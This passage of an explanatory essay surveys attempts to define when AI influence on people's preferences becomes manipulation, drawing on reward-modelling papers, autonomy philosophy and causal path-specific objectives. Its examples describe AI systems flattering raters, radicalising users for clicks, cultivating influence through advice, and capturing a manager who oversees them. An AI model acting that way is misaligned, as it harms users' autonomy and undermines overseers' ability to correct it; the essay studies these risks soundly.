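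| Constrained real-time reward | At each step, the person's at that step | Forbids any departure from the natural course | Often leaves the system with nothing to do |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, for the next step only | Ignores all later gains from influence | Still picks clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | Those of one cognitive state, chosen as the correct one | Encourages whatever that state favours | Somebody has to choose the state, and the system may push her away from it |
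| ParetoUD | Those of every state she could reach, each with a veto | Allows influence that no state rates below doing nothing | Often allows only doing nothing |

Final reward is the most permissive towards influence. In one step, showing Bob conspiracy theories turns him into someone who awards 100, while doing nothing turns him into someone who awards 10. Carroll and colleagues see a resemblance to a common way of training chatbots, in which people compare answers after reading them. Flattery can raise a rating under such a scheme, because the person has already been flattered when she gives it.

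A system can also have a reason to change someone's preferences when its score ignores the change. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He does nothing about it, though an AI assistant could motivate him. If he became a poet, he would hate it and score each step at −10. According to his initial preferences, the assistant should make him a poet and keep him writing forever. Natural shifts reward gives the same result, because without the assistant he would have kept wanting to be a poet. Under final reward, the best plan is for the assistant to push him to write at every step except the last and then stop, apparently so that he recovers his old ambition and approves of his years of poetry at the end.

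Myopic reward fails because some influence increases reward immediately. Clickbait gets a click today and disillusions the reader later, so a recommender that plans only one step ahead always chooses it. Planning further ahead can prevent this, and YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. But a longer horizon also makes slower kinds of influence possible and gives them time to increase reward, as with Bob. No choice of horizon is guaranteed to remove every incentive to influence people.

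Carroll and colleagues' own proposal is ParetoUD, where "UD" stands for "unambiguously desirable". A policy passes only if the person would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing in every cognitive state she could reach. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that can't be improved by the standards of one state without becoming worse by those of another. This permits influence that she would welcome in every state, but natural Bob rates any exposure to conspiracy theories below doing nothing, so in his case the system can only do nothing.

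The veto can also miss a harm. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and aims for two, and he scores his shortfall at −1. The system could frighten him about dehydration until he aims for three. He always drinks one unit less than he aims for, so he would then drink two, but he would score this at −5 because he would also be anxious. Carroll and colleagues still list frightening Charlie as the ParetoUD choice, though they mark it as hard to assess. This seems to be because the anxiety is part of the cognitive state. Calm Charlie prefers drinking two units to one, and so does anxious Charlie, who would be anxious either way. Neither comparison includes the harm of becoming anxious. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their reward functions can't directly score a move from one cognitive state to another, and suggest that adding such scores might help to capture autonomy.

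### Do eight failures show that nothing works?

From this comparison, Carroll and colleagues infer that a straightforward solution may not exist. Each notion either leads to influence that they consider undesirable in at least one example, or is so cautious that a system following it would often do nothing. These failures occur even though they assume that the system knows all of a person's reward functions and how they change. Better data would therefore not have prevented the failures, which come from conflict between the preferences a person holds at different times. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) builds on the model and also concludes that alignment remains underdetermined until somebody decides which of a person's changing preferences should count.

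But the failure of eight notions doesn't prove that every other notion would fail. An impossibility theorem would have to cover all of the infinitely many ways to score a complete history of world states, cognitive states and actions, as the argument about Sam the salesman covered every program. It would also need an agreed standard of adequacy, whereas Carroll and colleagues rely on their own judgements about which behaviour is acceptable, and say that readers may object to those judgements. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose preferences change without a theory of how to do it.

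The loop between influence and preferences does not make any of these notions inconsistent either. Carroll and colleagues prove that once someone has chosen how to score whole histories, the problem reduces to an ordinary decision process with fixed rewards, in which each state includes a record of everything so far. Someone could therefore program any of these notions for a model as small as Bob's, but the objection that they are inadequate remains.

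### One structure, two stories

An appendix to the paper contains a more general argument. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch. A personal-trainer program can nudge her to work out, which makes her energetic, or do nothing, which leaves her tired. Tired Diana scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Energetic Diana scores a nudge at 100 and no nudge at −100, and she applies these scores even to times when she is tired and won't want one. If we replace "nudge" with "show conspiracy theories" and "energetic" with "influenced", this is Bob's model, number for number. The argument then runs:

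1. Bob's case and Diana's have the same formal structure.
2. A rule that uses only the structure recommends the same thing in both.
3. Suppose that the right thing is to leave Bob alone but to nudge Diana.
4. Then any such rule is wrong about one of them.

The reasoning is valid, and resembles the argument about the two surgeons who say the same words. It depends on the right answers for Bob and Diana being different, which Carroll and colleagues assume only for the sake of argument. In their own list, leaving Diana on the couch is more or less acceptable, and nudging her is hard to assess because it may be paternalistic. Anyone who would leave both Bob and Diana alone has no reason here to give up ParetoUD. Bob makes a firmer pair with a six-year-old who hates reading lessons, loves them once he has started, and dislikes them again whenever they stop. Even if the child's numbers were the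 same as Bob's, most people would want the lessons to continue.

This excludes every definition whose verdict depends only on the five parts of the model, with the names of states and actions treated as labels. Making the formula more complicated doesn't help. Privileged reward is not excluded if somebody selects the natural state for Bob and the energetic one for Diana, but that choice is based on the story rather than the model's structure.

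A definition lies outside the class if it has more inputs, such as whether the material is true, whether the person asked for the service, or what she thinks of the change. Suppose Diana signed up for the trainer on a calm Sunday, knowing that she would complain on Monday, while Bob, when calm, wanted to avoid conspiracy theories. If the models included a third cognitive state for the calm person, they would no longer match. A commenter on Byrnes's post *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* suggests a related test, based on a principle of the philosopher Bas van Fraassen. Under this test, a change of opinion is legitimate if the person would now defer to the opinion she will hold afterwards. For example, many people avoid heroin even though they know they would enjoy it and want more, because they don't trust the opinion they would then have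 of it. The commenter adds that what makes a change legitimate is still a big question.

A sceptic could look for two new stories that agree on the extra inputs as well. This might work against any particular model, but each success would exclude only one more class. It could not work against a model that included everything relevant to the verdict, since two cases that deserve different verdicts must differ in some relevant way. Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument relies partly on an incomplete description, but answer that finding out everything relevant will be very hard in practice, especially in the form of rewards. A social media system may influence people's hobbies, travel plans and politics, and its designers can't choose the right judge by hand for every case. So definitions that use only the five parts face a barrier in principle, and richer ones face a practical barrier.

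### What if the system had done nothing?

Two of the eight notions refer to what a person would have wanted if the system had done nothing. This baseline is attractive because nothing the system does to Bob can change it.

Max Harms, who raised the objection about the chefs, suggested such a baseline as a stopgap in "Formal Faux Corrigibility" (2024). He doesn't know how to define the difference between good counsel and manipulation, so he would penalise a system for any shift, good or bad, in a person's values away from the baseline. He admits that this would discourage even a talk about the history of philosophy that changed our values in ways we would endorse on reflection. Byrnes thought Harms understated the problem, because even a plain fact can change what someone wants.

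Harms replied that he meant only terminal values, the things a person wants for their own sake, not plans. The system may tell him that a shop is closed, even if he then no longer wants to go there. It should not change how much he cares about pigs by telling him intense stories about their suffering. He compared this with a drive home when he learned that an accident had closed the road through a small town. He took a detour, but still wanted to get home. Byrnes conceded that he might have overstated his objection. He still can't use the stopgap himself, because he has no good idea how to give the kind of AI he studies an aim that relies on such an abstract distinction.

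The distinction handles the shop example, but the pig example is harder. A man who hears the stories might say that he always cared about suffering and has only learned where there is a lot of it. If he is right, only his beliefs and plans have changed, and the system did nothing wrong. Someone has to decide where his beliefs end and his values begin, but Carroll and colleagues point out that current techniques for learning people's preferences mix the two.

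Someone also has to define what counts as doing nothing, as with the recommender whose absence might mean a random feed or a competitor's feed. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat serving ordinary news as doing nothing, because a site that ranks posts by users' votes would probably serve it by default. They call this choice somewhat arbitrary. If they had treated clickbait as the default, switching a reader to news would have counted as the influence.

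The baseline's starting date also matters. Suppose a woman has talked to a companion app every day for ten years. One possible baseline is what she would want tomorrow if the app went silent today. This already includes every change the app made up to yesterday, so the app could greatly change what she wants through small steps. Another is what she would want if she had never installed the app. Somebody would then have to estimate how ten years of other friends, jobs and books would have affected her, and the app would have to serve those hypothetical wishes instead of her actual ones.

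We can use the baseline to check whether a system changed someone, but not whether it should have, because what happens without the system may also be bad. If a cousin is gradually teaching Bob to despise his neighbours, an app that reminded him of their kindness would move him off the baseline, while an app that did nothing would leave him on it.

### What would she want after ideal reflection?

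Byrnes also considers a baseline that allows for improvement: what the person would conclude by herself if she had unlimited time and good conditions for reflection. An influence is then counsel if it moves her towards those conclusions, and manipulation if it moves her away from them. The app could remind Bob of his neighbours' kindness without manipulating him if he would have come to value it through such reflection.

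Philosophers have long used similar standards. Roderick Firth proposed in 1952 that we judge things as an ideal observer would, and Richard Brandt described such an observer as fully informed, imaginative, impartial and calm. In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI alignment, proposed that AI should aim at what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. Carroll and colleagues object that nobody can ever be in such a state, so nobody can tell a system how they would score things if they were. Firth's observer, for example, would have to be omniscient. Their objection shows that the standard is hard to use, but not that it is undefined.

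Byrnes raises other doubts, which he says he hasn't thought about much. A person might go mad if she had infinite time. It is unclear how many people would end up with true beliefs, or whether a system that served their idealised conclusions would let them correct it today. He also asks whether the result of reflection is well defined. Suppose a woman would become a lifelong pacifist if she read soldiers' memoirs before refugees' memoirs, but not if she read them in the other order. Then an influence has no single conclusion to move her towards, and a system that chooses the order of her reading is choosing her conclusion. One could count only the conclusions she would reach in every order and leave the others without a verdict, as Kripke's method does with some sentences, but we don't know how many conclusions that would leave.

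The loop can also return if the reflection starts from preferences that the influence has already changed. If the man an AI system brainwashed into wanting only paper clips reflects for a thousand years, he may conclude that he wants even more of them. To avoid this, the reflection has to start from him as he was before the system influenced him, so this baseline also needs a starting date.

### Giving every self a vote

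One could combine the judges instead of selecting one. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew argues, roughly, that a person whose values will change should decide by a weighted average of what her past, present and future selves value. If we apply this to natural and influenced Bob with equal weights, showing him conspiracy theories scores (−100 + 100)/2 = 0 a day and doing nothing scores (10 − 100)/2 = −45, so the system should convert him. Doing nothing scores higher only if natural Bob has more than about 65 per cent of the weight. The calculation assumes that 100 points from one Bob are worth as much as 100 from the other, and philosophers and economists dispute whether such comparisons make sense.

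A commenter on Byrnes's post sketches a different vote, which he attributes with low confidence to the theory team at the Alignment Research Center. For each action the system could take, consider the person's long-term future self if it took that action. The system takes an action only if all of these selves, in aggregate, like it, so an action can't win just because the self it produces approves. Suppose the system could show her an overwhelmingly persuasive advertisement for turning the world into paper clips. The self who saw it would approve, but most of the selves never see it. When they ask an honest AI what the world would look like if she saw the advertisement, they hate the answer, so the system doesn't show it.

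The result still depends on the weights. Suppose one experience would raise her concern for cats relative to dogs by a full point, and no experience would lower it. If the selves with and without the experience count equally, the aggregate shifts by half a point. If the experience gets less weight because it would be complicated to arrange, the aggregate shifts by less. The proposal lets people ignore selves that have been through something "unambiguously not fine". That would exclude Bob's conspiracy-theorist self, but only because we have already decided that what the system did to Bob was wrong.

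L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) raises a problem for any vote that includes future selves. Some experiences, such as becoming a parent, change what a person values and also teach her something she couldn't have known beforehand. She therefore can't work out now how much her future self would value the result. Paul suggests she can instead choose based on whether she wants to discover who she would become. That may be a reasonable way to decide whether to have a child, because the choice is hers, but Bob never made such a choice about becoming a conspiracy theorist.

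## Can a definition of the process replace a definition of the result?

A process-based definition depends on how a belief or wish came about rather than on its content, so nobody has to choose between natural Bob's preferences and influenced Bob's. It relies on differences like the one between Bob and a woman who chooses to have a child.

### From approval to history

An influential earlier approach ignored history. In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt pointed out that people have desires about their desires. A smoker may want a cigarette and also want that craving not to move him. Roughly, according to Frankfurt, a person has the will she wants if the desire that moves her is the one she wants to move her. One could check this by asking her which of her desires she wants to act on and seeing whether she does. Frankfurt was writing about free will, but writers on autonomy adopted his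 idea, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* explains.

On accounts of this kind, it makes no difference how she acquired the higher-order desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) notes that on the strictest of these accounts, an addict counts as autonomous if he does not object to his addiction.

In his book *Autonomous Agents* (1995), Alfred Mele challenged this view with a thought experiment about two philosophers. Ann works almost all the time because over the years she has come to value her work above nearly everything else. Beth is just as talented but prefers an easier life. Their dean secretly hires brainwashers, who give Beth the same values as Ann. Beth now approves of her own values as wholeheartedly as Ann approves of hers. A definition that uses only present desires must classify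 both women the same way, so if Ann's values are her own and Beth's are not, every such definition is wrong about one of them. Someone who thinks origins are irrelevant can reply that Beth's new values are fully hers, but must then accept that the dean has done her autonomy no lasting harm.

The philosopher John Christman (1991), in *Autonomy and Personal History*, had already proposed a test that takes the past into account. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes its three conditions. In simpler words, a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if:

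- she didn't resist its development when she attended to it, or wouldn't have resisted if she had attended to it;
- her lack of resistance didn't come from factors that inhibit self-reflection;
- her reflection is minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

Beth fails the first condition, since she would have resisted if she had known what the brainwashers were doing. Ahmed probably fails it too. He approves of Bob's campaign once he has learned to love the button, but the condition depends on whether he would have resisted while Bob was at work. As Mele points out, the third condition covers only reflection on how the desire developed, so a woman who acquired a desire sensibly and has since lost the ability to reason would pass. Christman told Mele in correspondence that he would also require minimal rationality in the present.

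Under Mele's own later test, roughly, a desire is not a person's own if she acquired it in a way that bypassed her capacities for controlling her mental life, she didn't arrange this herself, and she can't now get rid of it. This test depends on what the process did to her, whereas Christman's depends on what she would have done. A smoker who books a hypnotist to cure his craving passes Mele's test because he arranged the hypnosis himself. Christman makes a similar allowance, arguing that for any process that seems to subvert autonomy, we can imagine someone who autonomously wants to form her choices that way.

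### Cutting the path through someone's tastes

These tests examine the person who has the wish, but designers can also apply the idea to the system that influences her, by removing its reason to change what she wants. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose this in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what state it ought to be in and easy to do harm by changing it deliberately. A user's preferences are one of their main examples. They train a system to ignore whatever it could gain by changing those preferences, rather than trying to define good ones.

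Suppose an app will show a woman either gardening videos or celebrity quarrels for two weeks, and its reward is the number of times she clicks. Its choice affects her clicks along these paths:

- videos → clicks
- videos → tastes → clicks

With her present tastes, she clicks on either six gardening videos or four quarrel videos a week. A week of quarrel videos would change her tastes, and in the second week she would click on ten quarrel videos but only one gardening video.

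| The app shows | Week 1 | Week 2, with the tastes she would really have | Total | Week 2, with her tastes held fixed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gardening | 6 | 6 | 12 | 6 | 12 |
| Quarrels | 4 | 10 | 14 | 4 | 8 |

An ordinary system shows her quarrels, because they get 14 clicks and gardening gets 12. A system with a path-specific objective shows her gardening, because it counts 12 clicks for gardening and only 8 for quarrels. Switching from gardening to quarrels loses four clicks through the videos themselves and gains six through the change in her tastes, and the path-specific objective counts only the loss. The ordinary system maximises U(a, Z(a)), where a is its action and Z(a) is the tastes that result. The other system maximises U(a, Z(d)), where d is a default action its designers chose. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an objective of this kind leaves no incentive to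 control the delicate part of the world, however many steps the decision process has.

Removing the incentive to change something is different from trying to keep it the same. In one of their examples, a robot wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns a reward of 1, and the short way would earn 10, but a man is standing in the path. An ordinary robot barges him into the river and takes the short way. If the man's position is delicate and the objective holds it at "on the path", the robot goes the long way round. If he falls in by accident, though, it takes the short way, because it responds to the world as it finds it. (The objective gives it no reason to pull him out, either.)

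The default still matters, as it did for do-nothing baselines. If the designers had chosen quarrels as the default, the app would score each option as if she already had the tastes that quarrels produce. Gardening would score 6 + 1 = 7 and quarrels 14, so the app would show her quarrels. Her tastes would then change as a side effect, although the app had no incentive to change them.

Side effects also appeared when Farquhar and colleagues tried the method in a simulated recommender, which they took from Krueger and colleagues. In the simulation, users become more interested in whatever they see. Path-specific objectives slowed but didn't stop the drift in users' preferences, with little loss of accuracy. Even a recommender that chose at random caused some drift, and an accurate one caused more because it kept showing people the same topics. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that the method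 makes a system safe only if the delicate part of the world is also "stable", meaning that unintended effects are unlikely to be bad. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because people hear many competing influences, but note that this would fail if the content that most interested a user also radicalised her.

*MONA* (2025) applies the same causal criterion to a training method in which a system optimises one step at a time, while an overseer's approval takes the longer-term consequences into account. The paper proves that the system has no incentive to control later states or rewards, so it would not gain by reshaping the overseer's tastes over a year. It still has an incentive to control the present state and the approval itself, so it might gain by flattering the overseer today.

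*The Veto Variable* (2026) uses causal paths to distinguish trust from what it calls capture. Suppose a manager can override an AI system and gradually stops doing so. If the system's behaviour affected her decision only because she observed it accurately, she has come to trust the system. If the system had an incentive to control what she knows or how she decides, and acted on it, it has captured her. The paper argues that a system that cared about people's welfare could still have such an incentive, unless it valued their informed decisions for their own sake. It also warns that a causal diagram can show that an incentive is possible, but not that a particular system has one or acts on it.

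### Legitimate changes of value

Path-specific objectives treat every gain from changing someone's tastes alike, whether the change is good or bad. Nora Ammann, an AI alignment researcher, wants to tell these changes apart. Ammann (2023) begins by arguing, in *1. Premise one*, that people's values are malleable. The post is part of *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, which claims that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate value changes nor prevent legitimate ones. The second requirement would make it wrong to lock Bob into his original preferences.

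Ammann compares three people who come to love jazz. Daniel falls asleep at a concert but suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening until he understands what his friend hears in it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Finley has no opinion about jazz until a recommender system serves one video after another. A few weeks later, Finley is obsessed. Nobody thinks loving jazz is wrong, so if Elsa's case is objectionable, the fault must lie in the process.

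Ammann suggests that legitimacy depends on how far the person directed the change herself and whether she could still slow, stop or redirect it. One could check this by asking, at each stage, what would have happened if the person had wanted to stop. Daniel could have stayed at home, but the cult undermined Elsa's ability to leave. Finley could have closed the app, though compulsive viewing may have made this harder. Ammann thinks this case has elements of both. She presents the test as a starting point and plans to try it on parenting and education.

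One reader objected that a change may be acceptable even if one can't stop halfway, just as it may be safer not to stop in the middle of a rope bridge. Ammann found the example somewhat persuasive. She also accepts that her standard would forbid some good changes, such as pressing a button that made everyone peaceful, because people would have no chance to refuse. She prefers this to the risks of giving up on legitimacy.

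*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) observes that learning can make a person's preferences better informed, but that some changes in values leave the person no better informed or more rational. To avoid manipulating someone whose values change in this way, a system would need the same distinction between legitimate and illegitimate change.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models in real life, includes a rubric meant to draw this line, between a user who adopted moral positions that feel foreign to her authentic self because of the AI and one who genuinely refined her values. Signs of distortion include a later feeling that the AI talked her into something, or resentment at having left a moral judgement to it. The rubric also requires explicit evidence that the AI caused the shift or the regret. These rules make the rubric easier to apply and guard against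 blaming the AI for what a therapist said. But if a chatbot won a user over completely, she would feel no regret and show none of these signs.

Even a detailed record of someone's choices may not reveal how that person's judgement changed. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) discusses people whose moral judgements shift gradually as they answer more questions. They may be giving the information less thought or working out what matters to them. A system should probably disregard the first kind of change and follow the second, but telling them apart requires knowing the mechanism behind the change.

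### Who approves of the approval?

A brainwasher can install a desire together with approval of it. This leads to the best-known objection to Frankfurt's approach:

1. A desire is a person's own only if she approves of it.
2. Her approval comes from other attitudes, which other people may have shaped.
3. So her approval counts only if those attitudes are her own.
4. By the first step, they are her own only if she approves of them too, and so on without end.

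This problem arises in ordinary upbringing as well as in brainwashing. A girl whose parents teach her to value hard work will probably grow up to approve of hard work, and of parents who teach it. Societies accept much of this shaping. *Constructive Alignment* mentions Aristotle's view that moral education should form desires through habit, as well as modern efforts to teach tolerance and discourage smoking.

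One could look for a fixed point, an answer consistent with the definition. Suppose a desire is Ann's own if and only if another desire of her own endorses it. She wants to work hard and to have her parents' respect, and each desire endorses the other, since hard work earns their respect and she wants their respect because they admire hard work. There are two fixed points, one where both desires are her own and one where neither is. If we start with no desires and add only those the rule supports, as in Kripke's construction, we never add any, so no desire is anyone's own. If we take the larger fixed point, both desires are Ann's own, but they are equally Beth's own if the brainwashers installed both in her. Christman makes a related objection to theories that require only that a person's desires fit together, since somebody could manipulate a person's whole life coherently.

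Frankfurt instead tried rules for stopping the regress. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, he appealed first to a person's "decisive commitments" and later to her satisfaction with her motives, meaning she feels no restlessness or resistance. Either rule ends the regress, but neither helps with Beth's case, because she is committed and perfectly satisfied.

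Christman ends it with a condition that doesn't mention approval. If a sleepless recruit accepts a sect's teaching because he is too tired to think, we can say that exhaustion inhibited his reflection without asking whether he approves of being tired. But we still need to explain which factors inhibit reflection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls an account incomplete if it just stipulates that some influences pervert a person's reasoning and others don't. One answer is that the harmful influences make a person less sensitive to the reasons they have. We then need to know what those reasons are, which is partly a question of value.

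A baseline could also stop the regress. We can test each desire by the attitudes the person had just before it developed, and test those by earlier ones, until we reach childhood. But a six-year-old who hates her reading lessons would have resisted them even more if she had understood that they would make her love books. If we test her love of books by her attitudes at six, it isn't her own. Testing it by her adult attitudes doesn't avoid the problem, because the lessons have already shaped them. We could set the baseline at eighteen, but then everything that happened earlier would go unexamined, including a childhood in a cult.

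Mele's test handles the beginning of life better, because it requires only the absence of a certain kind of history. A wish counts as the person's own unless she acquired it in a way that bypassed her control and can't get rid of it, so early wishes need nobody's approval. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* similarly holds that autonomous people need not create their values from nothing but must be able to assess them critically. On this view, an upbringing that teaches a girl to value work is harmless unless it leaves her unable to question that value.

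This ends the regress but requires an independent account of the capacities that matter. *Autonomy, Regress, and Manipulation* reports that Sarah Buss and Peter Railton instead take the regress as a reason to stop explaining autonomy through deliberation or endorsement. The paper itself defends deliberation by grounding autonomy in a person's nature as a being who reflects rationally.

### Can a good teacher be indifferent?

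Byrnes considers another process-based test, under which an AI system may inform people but must not try to make them want anything in particular. He thinks this fits our intuitions quite well but would rule out good teaching. He hopes future systems will explain difficult and unfamiliar ideas to us, especially about AI safety. Good explainers notice where a listener is confused and try something else, because they care whether she understands. If a system didn't care what she came to believe, its explanations would be hard to follow. Since beliefs affect desires, a system that tries to change what she believes is also influencing what she wants.

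This is a good objection to complete indifference, but one can be indifferent to some effects and not others. Recall the tutoring program that gets a boy through his fractions test by making him afraid of losing its friendship. It can raise his mark along two paths:

- lessons → understanding → mark
- lessons → fear → mark

A path-specific objective could exclude the path through fear and keep the one through understanding. The program would still try a different explanation if the first one failed, but frightening him would not help it meet its objective. One commenter on Byrnes's post similarly suggested that a system should not optimise for influencing people's beliefs except in certain permitted ways, which would depend on the situation.

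Deciding which paths to permit is harder. Another commenter observed that a sincere conspiracy theorist may teach just as a good explainer does, noticing where his listener is confused, looking for better examples and wanting her to understand. If we would accept one teacher but not the other, we are judging them partly by whether what they teach is true. That is a fact about the result, though it doesn't depend on the listener's wishes. We can check a lesson on fractions against known answers, but Byrnes wants systems to explain discoveries that people haven't made yet, and nobody may know the answers for those.

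The objection therefore rules out a process-based definition that ignores every result, but not process-based definitions in general. It also shows how much the approach depends on drawing beliefs and desires as separate parts of the diagram, which is difficult in cases like the man who heard stories about pigs.

### Steering a fair procedure

A procedure can be open and honest at every step and still produce whatever result its organiser wants. Suppose a woman is choosing among three flats. When she compares two of them, she prefers the one that is better in at least two of three ways.

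| | Rent | Quiet | Journey to work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | A | B | C |
| Second | B | C | A |
| Worst | C | A | B |

A renter prefers flat A to flat B because of the rent and the journey, B to C because of the rent and the quiet, and C to A because of the quiet and the journey. An estate agent shows her two flats, lets her reject one, and then shows her the third. If he wants her to take C, the most expensive, he starts with A and B. She rejects B and then chooses C over A. To get her to take A, he would start with B and C. He tells her nothing false, she makes every choice herself, and she can leave whenever she likes.

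He has to show the flats in some order. Some defenders of "nudges", which are subtle influences on how people choose, argue that deliberately framing a decision isn't manipulative if some framing is inevitable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies with the example of a man on a crowded subway car. He can't avoid bumping into people, but this doesn't excuse him for deliberately bumping a rival for a job out of the door.

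The agent would probably pass Ammann's test, since the woman could stop or ask to see the flats again. Her choice might fail Christman's first condition, because she would presumably have resisted if she had known why he chose that order. Whether it fails depends on what "attending to the process" includes, since she attended to each comparison she made but not to the ones he avoided. Christman could also say that she isn't minimally rational, because he requires preferences not to be circular. Her choice would then not be autonomous, but the fault would lie in her preferences and not in what the agent did with them.

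*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models a slower version of the problem. In each round, a person chooses between a hard task worth 1 to her and an easy one worth 0. Without advice, she always chooses the hard task. Suppose an adviser has built up an influence of 0.3 over her but only recommends what she would have done anyway. She still gets 1 every round, and no single piece of advice is objectionable. But she is now guaranteed only 0.7, because the adviser could start recommending the easy task. Someone who looked only at her results would miss this loss of control.

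In the paper's model, capping the adviser's influence doesn't remove the incentive to cultivate it if the cap leaves room to cultivate any. The adviser has this incentive because it gets a bonus for the person's approval, and without the bonus the incentive disappears. The model is a small mathematical example, so we can't use it to estimate how much influence real advisers acquire. But the results suggest that a process-based definition has to cover the whole relationship as well as each conversation.

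### What people still have to decide

These definitions are consistent. Christman's and Mele's definitions refer to a person's past, which her present verdict can't change, and a path-specific objective is well defined once its designers have fixed the default. The same-structure argument doesn't apply to these definitions either, because they use information about history that the five parts of Carroll and colleagues' model leave out.

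It is less clear whether they are adequate. They can separate Ann from Beth, which no definition based on present desires can do. But suppose two fathers use the same bedtime stories, praise and patient example, one to raise a tolerant son and the other to raise a bigot. A purely process-based definition must classify both fathers' influence the same way. Ammann could accept this, because she treats the legitimacy of a change and the goodness of the resulting values as separate questions. Anyone who thinks that only the second father wronged his son needs a definition that also depends on the result.

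A bigger problem is that these definitions are hard to use. Nobody can rerun Ann's childhood to see what she would have resisted. Christman, in *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, acknowledges that a test based on reflection seems to assume more self-knowledge than most people can achieve, and that reflecting can itself be disruptive. Path-specific objectives face a similar difficulty, because no experiment can show a woman two weeks of quarrels while leaving her with the tastes she would have had without them. Farquhar and colleagues point out that experiments can't identify the effect along each path, except over a single time step. Designers can calculate these effects in a simulation, and doing so added less than 15 per cent to the training time of Farquhar and colleagues' recommender. For real people, designers would have to rely on further assumptions, and states of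 mind such as beliefs are already hard to observe.

Each test also needs somebody to settle certain questions before anyone can apply it.

| Test | What one checks | What people have to decide first |
|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | Whether she approves of the desire that moves her | What counts as approval |
| Christman | Whether she would have resisted its development | Which factors inhibit reflection, and how much of the process she has to consider |
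| Mele | Whether it bypassed her control and she can't get rid of it | Which capacities give her control |
| Ammann | Whether she directed the change and could have stopped it | How hard stopping can be before she no longer "could" |
| Farquhar and colleagues | Whether the system's objective rewards it for changing anything delicate | What is delicate, what causes what, and what the default is |

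Once designers have made the decisions in the last row, a computer can apply the definition without further judgement, so it is a full formalisation. Farquhar and colleagues describe the choice of what to treat as delicate as a complicated ethical decision. That choice also limits how durable the definition can be. If an app's objective ignores every gain that comes through a woman's tastes, the app gains nothing by changing them. But it can still gain from keeping her up late if tired people click more and her sleep was not listed as delicate.

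## Does a definition survive being published and optimised against?

A definition that works when it is published can work badly a year later. One reason is that sellers and software can exploit its gaps. A seller can switch to a tactic that isn't on the banned list, and an app can keep its users up late because nobody listed sleep as delicate. The people the definition describes may also change, because they hear it and come to see themselves differently.

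### When people grow into a diagnosis

Ian Hacking's "looping effects" concern the people a concept describes. In his 2006 essay *Making Up People*, he gives the example of multiple personality, a diagnosis for patients who seem to switch between distinct selves. A few psychiatrists began making this diagnosis around 1970, and more and more unhappy people then showed the symptoms. Early patients had two or three personalities, but within a decade the average was 17. Psychiatrists came to see the larger number as typical, and later patients heard the disorder described that way.

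Hacking called such people "moving targets". Whether a definition has to change as they do depends on its wording. A psychiatrist who required two or more personalities could have kept the same definition throughout the decade, although more patients met it each year, while one who required two or three would have had to revise it. The case shows that publishing a description of typical patients can make it out of date, but it doesn't show that every definition of the disorder must go out of date.

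An experiment with chatbots may show how such a loop could start for manipulation. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, 488 people sought advice from a chatbot that had a harmful hidden aim. Some saw labels that named the manipulative tactics in its replies and the incentives behind them. Their beliefs moved 78 per cent less towards the hidden aim than those of people who saw no labels, and they thought the chatbot less ethical and less reliable.

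Naming the tactics therefore seems to have made them less effective. But the labels also revealed the chatbot's goal, so the experiment can't show how much of the change came from the names. It also tested only how people respond to the labels, because nobody trained the chatbot to get round them. The labels prevented much of the manipulation if manipulation is defined by changed beliefs, but not if it is defined by tactics, because the chatbot used manipulative tactics on both groups.

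### Models that make themselves true or false

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie studied similar loops in finance. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (De Unánue and Sobrino, 2026) summarises his three kinds of "performativity": people use a model, its use changes what they do, or its use makes the world more like the model. His main example of the last kind is the Black–Scholes–Merton model, which gives a price for an option (a right to buy or sell a share later at a price fixed now). When an options exchange opened in Chicago in 1973, prices often differed from the model's. Traders began to carry printed sheets of the model's prices, buying options that were priced below them and selling those priced above, which pushed market prices towards the model's.

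In his 2006 book *An Engine, Not a Camera*, MacKenzie also describes "counterperformativity", in which using a model makes the world less like it. His example is portfolio insurance, a strategy derived from option theory in which funds sell shares or futures as prices fall. It works if a fund's own sales hardly affect the market. In October 1987 many funds tried to sell at once, which may have deepened the crash. Option prices have since departed from the original model in a persistent pattern.

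Publishing a definition could make labels based on it more accurate or less accurate. Suppose a regulator awards a badge to online shops that rarely steer their customers covertly. Some shops may stop steering in order to keep the badge, which would make it more accurate. But customers may also stop comparing prices once they see a badge. Covert steering would then be more profitable, and shops with the badge may do more of it, making the badge less accurate. The regulator would have to inspect the shops again to find out which effect was stronger.

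Neither of MacKenzie's examples shows that definitions can't last. After 1987, traders kept the formula but varied one of its inputs, the expected size of price swings, from option to option. They revised a claim about prices without changing the definition of an option.

### Goodhart's law

Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, formulated his law in 1975 with monetary policy in mind. He observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once the authorities use it for control.

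Suppose a regulator wants fewer people to make phone purchases they later regret. She notices that regret is more common after calls with many countdown warnings, such as "only two minutes left", so she fines firms £1 for each warning. Assume every call ends in a sale.

| Script | Warnings per call | Customers in 100 who regret buying | Profit per call before the fine | Profit per call after it |
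|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0 | 5 | £4.00 | £4.00 |
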